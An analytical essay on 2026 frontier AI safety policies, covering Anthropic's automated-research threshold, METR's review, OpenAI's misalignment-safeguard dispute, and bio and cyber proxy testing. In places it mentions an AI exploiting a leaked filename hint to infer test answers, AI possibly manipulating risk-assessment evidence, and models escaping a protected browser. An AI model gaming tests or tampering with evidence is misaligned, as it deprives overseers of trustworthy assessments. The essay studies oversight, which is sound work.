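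Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, replaced the fixed levels for future models with arguments about risk. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do alone and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations unless its competitors do something comparable or it has a clear lead. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as public but not binding.

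Part of Anthropic's reasoning in version 3.0 was that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It had already stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed so often. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that preset capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

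Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world could become less safe. It added that some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because crossing one could force it into expensive safeguards or a pause.

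Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They later became more positive, partly because the old commitment was weaker than it looked, since a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and thought it better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it wouldn't honour.

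Anthropic's argument about evidence is stronger than its case for weaker duties. Uncertain tests are a good reason to replace a fixed score with a broader argument about risk, but not to do less once a company has accepted that argument. Anthropic could have made its evidence flexible and kept the pause binding. To justify dropping the pause, it needs its separate argument about competition, which would hold even if the tests were perfect. The new policy does reduce the incentive to find evidence inconclusive, because concluding that a model has crossed a threshold now has lighter consequences for the company. But Anthropic still sets its goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge such arguments.

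Anthropic has kept changing its thresholds. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised the automated-research threshold in two of them. In May it also rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model now meets it if it could replace a scarce specialist in making weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold sets a lower level of harm but seems to require a more capable model.

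Anthropic publishes a log of these changes, and its board has to approve them, so they are easier to follow than Microsoft's changes to its definition of "topological". But Anthropic's changes still make it difficult to compare a determination from March with one from July. A company could avoid that problem by judging each model under both the old and new wording for a while after a revision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

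In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, rather than at a user's request.

The disputed text is in the row for High cyber capability in OpenAI's table of thresholds. One column lists what the company must do, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's protection against every other risk. The sentence describing this risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy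 capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability came with long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Its critics read the instruction as applying to any model with High cyber capability.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already treated the same row as ambiguous, saying that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's reading explains why the row mentions autonomy at all. But the critics' reading is more natural, because a condition on when a safeguard applies belongs with the safeguard, not in the description of the risk. OpenAI's reading also makes the duty depend on a capability that the company had not fully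 worked out how to assess. The framework places long-range autonomy in a research category and describes the thinking about its risks as "not yet sufficiently mature" for formal tracking.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, so an official answer would have to come from that office or a court. OpenAI could have avoided the question by clarifying the clause before releasing the model. The company's August 2026 monitoring rules are less open to this kind of dispute. They apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol, whether or not anyone has established that the model is autonomous.

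## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research led to a longer dispute than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about how to read one row of a table. The dispute was longer because the threshold depends on how fast AI is improving and why, and both are hard to measure. In a document dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met in a filing for its planned share sale.

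### What has to double

The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five, or if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", probably because of automated research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing the company's staff, so the dispute was about acceleration.

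Acceleration is dramatic if AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup":

Baseline rate: 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year

Doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year

Because growth compounds, the doubled rate is 81-fold rather than 18-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which is three years of ordinary improvement.

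The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some index of capability. If progress without AI would have slowed to 5 points a year, and AI tools bring it back up to 10, the new rate is double the expected rate but only equal to the past one, so the threshold isn't met. If extra compute alone would have raised the rate to 12 points, a new rate of 20 also isn't enough, because it is double the past rate but below the 24 needed to double the expected one.

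In July 2026, Anthropic said explicitly that if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, there may be no reason to expect progress to speed up further. The company wants the threshold to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the work of building their successors. It acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The rule on causes is looser. Automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. AI doesn't have to double the pace of progress by itself. If other causes raise the pace to 1.2 times the past rate and AI raises it from there to 2 times, AI accounts for most of the increase.

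The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act before the doubling shows up in test results. But the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be or how far ahead it may look, so a company meets the wording whether it expects the doubling next month or in three years. The policy also doesn't set a minimum period for the new rate, since the three-generation rule applies only to the baseline.

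The April 2026 edit settled a different ambiguity. In version 3.0 of the policy, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either progress in overall capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress. Version 3.4 explains that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. It also doesn't specify the baseline years, so anyone applying the test has to choose them.

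### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double. Cotra works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, but didn't take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

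Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiment compute matter about equally, and combines them with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If AI doesn't increase the compute available for experiments, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires about 4 to 9 times as much labour.

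Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, with each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, including the reading and talking. That is a much larger gain than hiring ten times as many people would bring, because they would get in one another's way.

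The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April by an AI safety research organisation, uses a similar formula:

overall progress = ⅔ × labour^0.55 + ⅓

The formula assumes that two-thirds of ordinary progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and that experiment compute stays at its usual level. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. The table shows the labour speed-up needed to double progress under different assumptions.

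| Source | Assumption | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess | Labour exponent of 0.55 | About 5 |
| Redwood Research's formula, with labour mattering more | Labour exponent of 0.7 | About 4 |
| Redwood Research's formula, with labour mattering less | Labour exponent of 0.3 | About 21 |
| Cotra, when the acceleration begins | Labour exponent of 0.5 | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, several months later | As above, with ideas getting harder to find | Perhaps 10 |
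| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | The project's own forecasting model | About 8 |
| Anthropic in April, according to Redwood Research | About ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported | About 40 |

By Redwood Research's formula, doubling every researcher's speed would increase overall progress by only about 30%, so the reading that Anthropic excluded in April would have set a much lower threshold.

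Cotra derived the tenfold figure by assuming that progress has doubled, so it can't show that the doubling happened. Cotra notes that the figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. These reports are weak support, since people are poor judges of such gains. When staff reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research guessed that the true speed-up was closer to 1.55 times. People who say they are four times as productive may mean that today's tasks would take four times as long without AI. Some of those tasks may be low-value work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

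The November figures cast doubt on Anthropic's April estimate that progress would not double until staff reported a fortyfold gain. If progress has roughly doubled at a reported twelvefold gain, the estimate was too high and would have made the threshold seem much further away than it was.

### February's survey of 16 people

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined under its previous policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

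In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had reached the top of its automated tests, so the tests could no longer measure how far the models were from the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the argument then depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

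METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. A rule-out therefore needs a separate check on its evidence, because a company can reach the right answer with a poor argument and then use the same argument for a stronger model.

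### August's "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the dispute was over how large the speed-up from AI was. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

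METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A leading indicator is an early sign of progress that benchmark scores don't yet show. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a best guess but misleading as a summary. It left out the company's doubts, which outsiders would have needed most in the public version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. The World Meteorological Organization, by contrast, gave a margin of error with its temperature reading for 2024.

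The indicator didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because AI also had to be a substantial cause of the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors explained the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

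These judgements were mostly about the acceleration Anthropic had already observed. The policy also covers expected acceleration, and with an indicator at 1.97, a doubling in the near future was easy to expect. If the policy had set a time limit on "expect", Anthropic would have had to state in August whether it expected a doubling within, say, six months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mainly for data analysis. It couldn't search Anthropic's systems freely and had limited access to unreleased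 models.

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate it had achieved between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is a judgement based on all the evidence METR saw, although some commentators have called it a confidence interval.

In its published calculation, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so the index alone can't show whether the pace was slightly above or below it. The estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested the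 estimate may have dropped because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Like Anthropic, METR thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the rate of progress had exactly doubled and the 80% estimate were right, the rate without AI's contribution would still be 1.2 times the old one.

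Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

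Anthropic's reason is credible, because evidence about what speeds up AI research could help a competitor speed up its own. But it also means the public evidence will probably be weakest when a claim of acceleration is most important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thought METR was implying that the unpublished evidence was stronger than the published evidence. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. METR was more cautious, noting that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Congress might therefore find the full evidence less decisive than Mowshowitz expects.

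### What the capability index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit the scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Under this formula, a rise from 98% to 99% requires about the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few faulty questions can therefore distort the results once models approach a perfect score. Researchers have to keep adding harder tests to measure further progress.

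The size of a point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect METR's estimate. If every index value were multiplied by ten, both the old and new rates would be ten times as large and their ratio would still be 1.9. It matters more whether equal steps on the index correspond to equal steps in the "effective scaleup" of the policy's example. If they don't, a doubling of the rate on the index might not be a doubling in the policy's sense.

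A more serious limit is the type of task that benchmarks contain. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered METR's central result significant but thought it unclear how far it applied to more complex real-world work. Such work includes choosing which experiments to run, which matters a great deal in AI research.

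The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. METR's baseline period includes the first reasoning models, so more recent progress is compared with progress that was already fast. AI tools may also have helped Anthropic's researchers during part of that period. If so, the baseline includes AI's contribution, which the policy requires it to exclude, and the comparison understates the true acceleration.

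### A one-time jump or a lasting change of pace

The index could have risen quickly because Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, called Mythos. Suppose capabilities normally improve by 15 points a year, and a new class adds 10 points once. That year's gain of 25 points is 1.7 times the normal rate, but the next year's gain is 15 again. The policy is about a trend that is likely to lead to further acceleration, and a single jump isn't such a trend.

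Mowshowitz considers a jump followed by a return to the old pace a valid reading of the public models alone, although he always doubted it. METR's graph also includes unreleased models, which he thinks rule this reading out. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document of test results published with a model) and rose to about 1.9 with the newest internal models.

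The data could still reflect both a jump and faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the data well. The commenter suspected that two of the unreleased models were versions of public ones, because they had the same dates. If so, they provide less independent evidence than two separate models would.

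On this reading, progress has accelerated but hasn't doubled. The graph includes too few models since October 2025 to distinguish the two explanations reliably, and METR may have used the redacted data to choose between them. More releases should help, because the effect of a jump on the trend fades while a faster pace continues.

They will help less if the tests stop working. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's tests had already reached their limit in February. An evaluator may therefore be confident that models are improving fast but unable to tell whether the pace is 1.6 or 2.2 times the old one, which is the distinction the threshold requires.

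### The threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in the documents for its share sale. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, the company declared, according to Zinner, that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

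In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. But acceleration is a property of a series of models, so a system card is a poor place to judge it. In the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic had made a related argument that any acceleration already visible came from older models and so didn't count against the new one. Redwood Research objected in April that if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

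Anthropic's best reason for relying on expectation is that much of its evidence, in the words of the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". Faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, so a safety rule based on those scores would take effect after the change it was meant to catch. Climate scientists have the same problem with a twenty-year average, and some also propose using forecasts.

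The objection is that outsiders can't assess Anthropic's forecast. Zinner notes that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share. Anthropic may have good grounds for its expectation, but outsiders can't check whether the forecast was accurate without a published figure to compare with the result.

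Cotra thinks Anthropic could have gone further. On 6 November, four days before the determination, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, judging by METR's report and the wording of the policy. The published index is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, since the estimate of 1.9 is just below 2 and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic had good reason to treat an observed doubling as unproven. It relied instead on a forecast, which it withheld with less justification.

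### What the determination changed

The determination didn't commit Anthropic to a pause. The company wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy attaches several plans to the threshold but gives no deadline for any of them. Anthropic intends to complete ambitious research projects on security, the first of which it had launched by April. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the AI itself. It wants its internal testers to become better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

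Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even an insider with the greatest possible access couldn't use its models to help cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on every employee, including the chief executive. The developer should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in its risk assessments. Anthropic would have to delay its work to meet these standards if it had, or was about to develop, a model past the threshold and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models is difficult to get.

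In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a laboratory would change its threshold or find a way to ignore it if a crossing seemed harmless. Anthropic had revised the definition in July, but in November it declared the threshold met without revising it again, which counts against the prediction. However, the policy requires so little immediate change that the declaration wasn't a hard test of whether the company would honour a threshold that required major changes.

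It isn't clear whether the determination triggers a compulsory outside review. One part of the policy requires this review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but hasn't concluded that any current model crosses it, so it could argue that the requirement doesn't yet apply. However, the policy's table of thresholds lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, without requiring that a particular model has crossed it. Requiring review is the more natural reading, because the policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold through expected progress. Otherwise, Anthropic could act early on a forecast without having to let anyone outside the company examine that forecast.

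## Deciding on biological and cyber thresholds from proxy tests

Anthropic can observe how fast its own models improve, but not whether one would enable a novice to make a biological weapon, because the only direct test would be to let someone try. Nobody can stage a real attack on a hospital's computers to test a model either. Companies therefore judge these thresholds from proxy tests, which stop well short of the harm itself.

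Evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. Knowledge tests are easy to run and repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate how useful it is. Simulated tasks have the model do part of the work, such as breaking into a practice network, while uplift trials measure what people can do with its help. Anthropic used all of these for Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that it also released to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for the two that it couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work. Weapons evaluators have few cases with known answers to check their proxy tests against, unlike quantum teams, which can validate theirs on smaller circuits.

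### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial tests whether AI adds anything to what people could do without it. The organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and an AI model. Graders then judge the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. A common measure of uplift is the risk ratio:

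risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. Without the internet-only group, a high success rate might show only that the task was easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which all eight participants did surprisingly well, with or without AI, and the company found no evidence of uplift.

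Anthropic's later trials tested planning instead. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. A similar trial in 2023, using older models, had found no significant difference. But someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out in a laboratory.

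The largest public laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were taught only safety and, in a short course, how to use AI. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters, while the other could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

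| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks completed (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell-growing task completed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is very uncertain. The interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If five more AI users had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.8. The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but the researchers added that analysis after the trial. They also found that more AI users than internet users reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

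Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues concluded that AI gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures. That seems right for the models and users of mid-2025, but the trial can't show how much a later model would help or what people with more practice at using AI could achieve.

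Anthropic's 2026 trials used newer models but far fewer people. In a chemical planning exercise with Mythos 5, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported moderate uplift, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad plan could change the result a lot. In a biological exercise with five teams of three, every plan had critical gaps.

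### Why passing a test proves so little

To rule out danger, a proxy test must measure an ability that a dangerous model would need. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory work, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through that work. But a model that can answer them may still be a poor guide, which is why Anthropic found its quick biology tests ambiguous once its models passed them.

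Some of these tests quickly became too easy for models. On one virology test, where specialists averaged 22%, Claude went from below the level of world-class experts to well above it within a year, and Mythos 5 scored 56%. By February 2026, models had saturated Anthropic's AI research tests, meaning they had reached the top of the scale.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the scoring. OpenAI uses four tests to help decide whether a model reaches its High level in biology, which means the model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated its scores with every refusal counted as correct.

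| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the hands-on test only because of this adjustment. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so OpenAI gave the model credit for about 16 questions it hadn't answered. The adjustment is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but the adjusted score is an upper limit rather than a measurement. OpenAI also thinks the hands-on test and the test of unpublished protocols may be saturated, and is considering retiring both.

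Scores can also fall without any loss of ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, slightly below Anthropic's 0.80 mark for notable capability, while an earlier model had scored 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded, and did not treat it as reassuring. That was probably correct, but the test can no longer rule out notable capability if the company would attribute a low score to something other than a lack of ability.

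OpenAI's models still fail its tests for the Critical level in biology, which includes helping experts create highly dangerous new threats. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI set those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and said that three of the four were difficult to set. All four tests ask the model to predict the result of an experiment, such as how a mutation changes a protein, but OpenAI lists creative ideas among the main obstacles to a new biological threat. Low scores are therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model could help experts create one.

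OpenAI is retiring an older test partly because it leaked information about the answer. The test gave the model five proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some versions of the model inferred that only one would, because the name of a file setting included "single_true".

### Safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. The model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

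OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level in biology, Fortune (2025) reported. In July OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

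Hong and colleagues' trial provides some of the best evidence on whether these precautions were necessary. Its results suggest that the leading models of that summer did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, but the trial couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter for a weapon capable of killing thousands. It was still under way when the two companies had to decide, so neither had the results.

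A precautionary classification helps only if the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking software did not cover the platforms where contractors rated its models. Anthropic had classified its models cautiously, but it didn't know about this gap for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had not come from its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

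### From "significant help" to replacing a specialist

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic edited its novel-weapons threshold, replacing "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

In the policy's footnotes, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. The team lacks one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and to meet the new test, the model has to make up for that person from designing a weapon through to using it. This test is more concrete than "significant help", but it is harder to show that a model meets it, because a model could make a team much more dangerous without replacing the missing specialist.

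The edit didn't officially change any model's status, because Anthropic had already judged its earlier models to be below the threshold. But it may have determined the result for Mythos 5, released two weeks later. In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 didn't cross the new threshold but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if they had it without safeguards. That is very close to the old wording, but the old threshold also required a higher level of harm, so only judging the model under both wordings could show whether it would have crossed the old threshold.

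The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace specialists came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each of six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

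This result is striking, but every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. It was also so small that, if the two kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic also had evidence against substitution, since reviewers found that the model rarely produced truly new ideas and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already noticed.

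Anthropic handled doubt about its two weapons thresholds in opposite ways. It classed Mythos 5 as over the known-weapons threshold because it lacked compelling evidence to the contrary. It judged the model to be near the novel-weapons threshold but below it. gentic.news argues that this kind of gap in the evidence creates a bias towards "not crossed". The bias had limited practical effect here because Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research and planned to give vetted users access to the full capabilities.

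### Cyber tests on real software

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test the dangerous capability much more directly. They can give a model a copy of a real browser or operating system in an isolated environment and see whether it breaks in, so they don't have to infer as much from test questions.

Such tests let OpenAI go from saying in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra to concluding that it had them. OpenAI had classed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke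 out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

This is much stronger evidence than a score on a knowledge test. But OpenAI's most detailed examples involve a browser and an operating system, so readers have to trust its judgement that Astra's ability extends to the "many" systems in the threshold.

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so its models have no comparable label. The company still restricted access to Mythos 5, partly because of the model's cyber abilities. In the launch announcement (archived on gwern.net), Anthropic wrote that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". In September it said the successors to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

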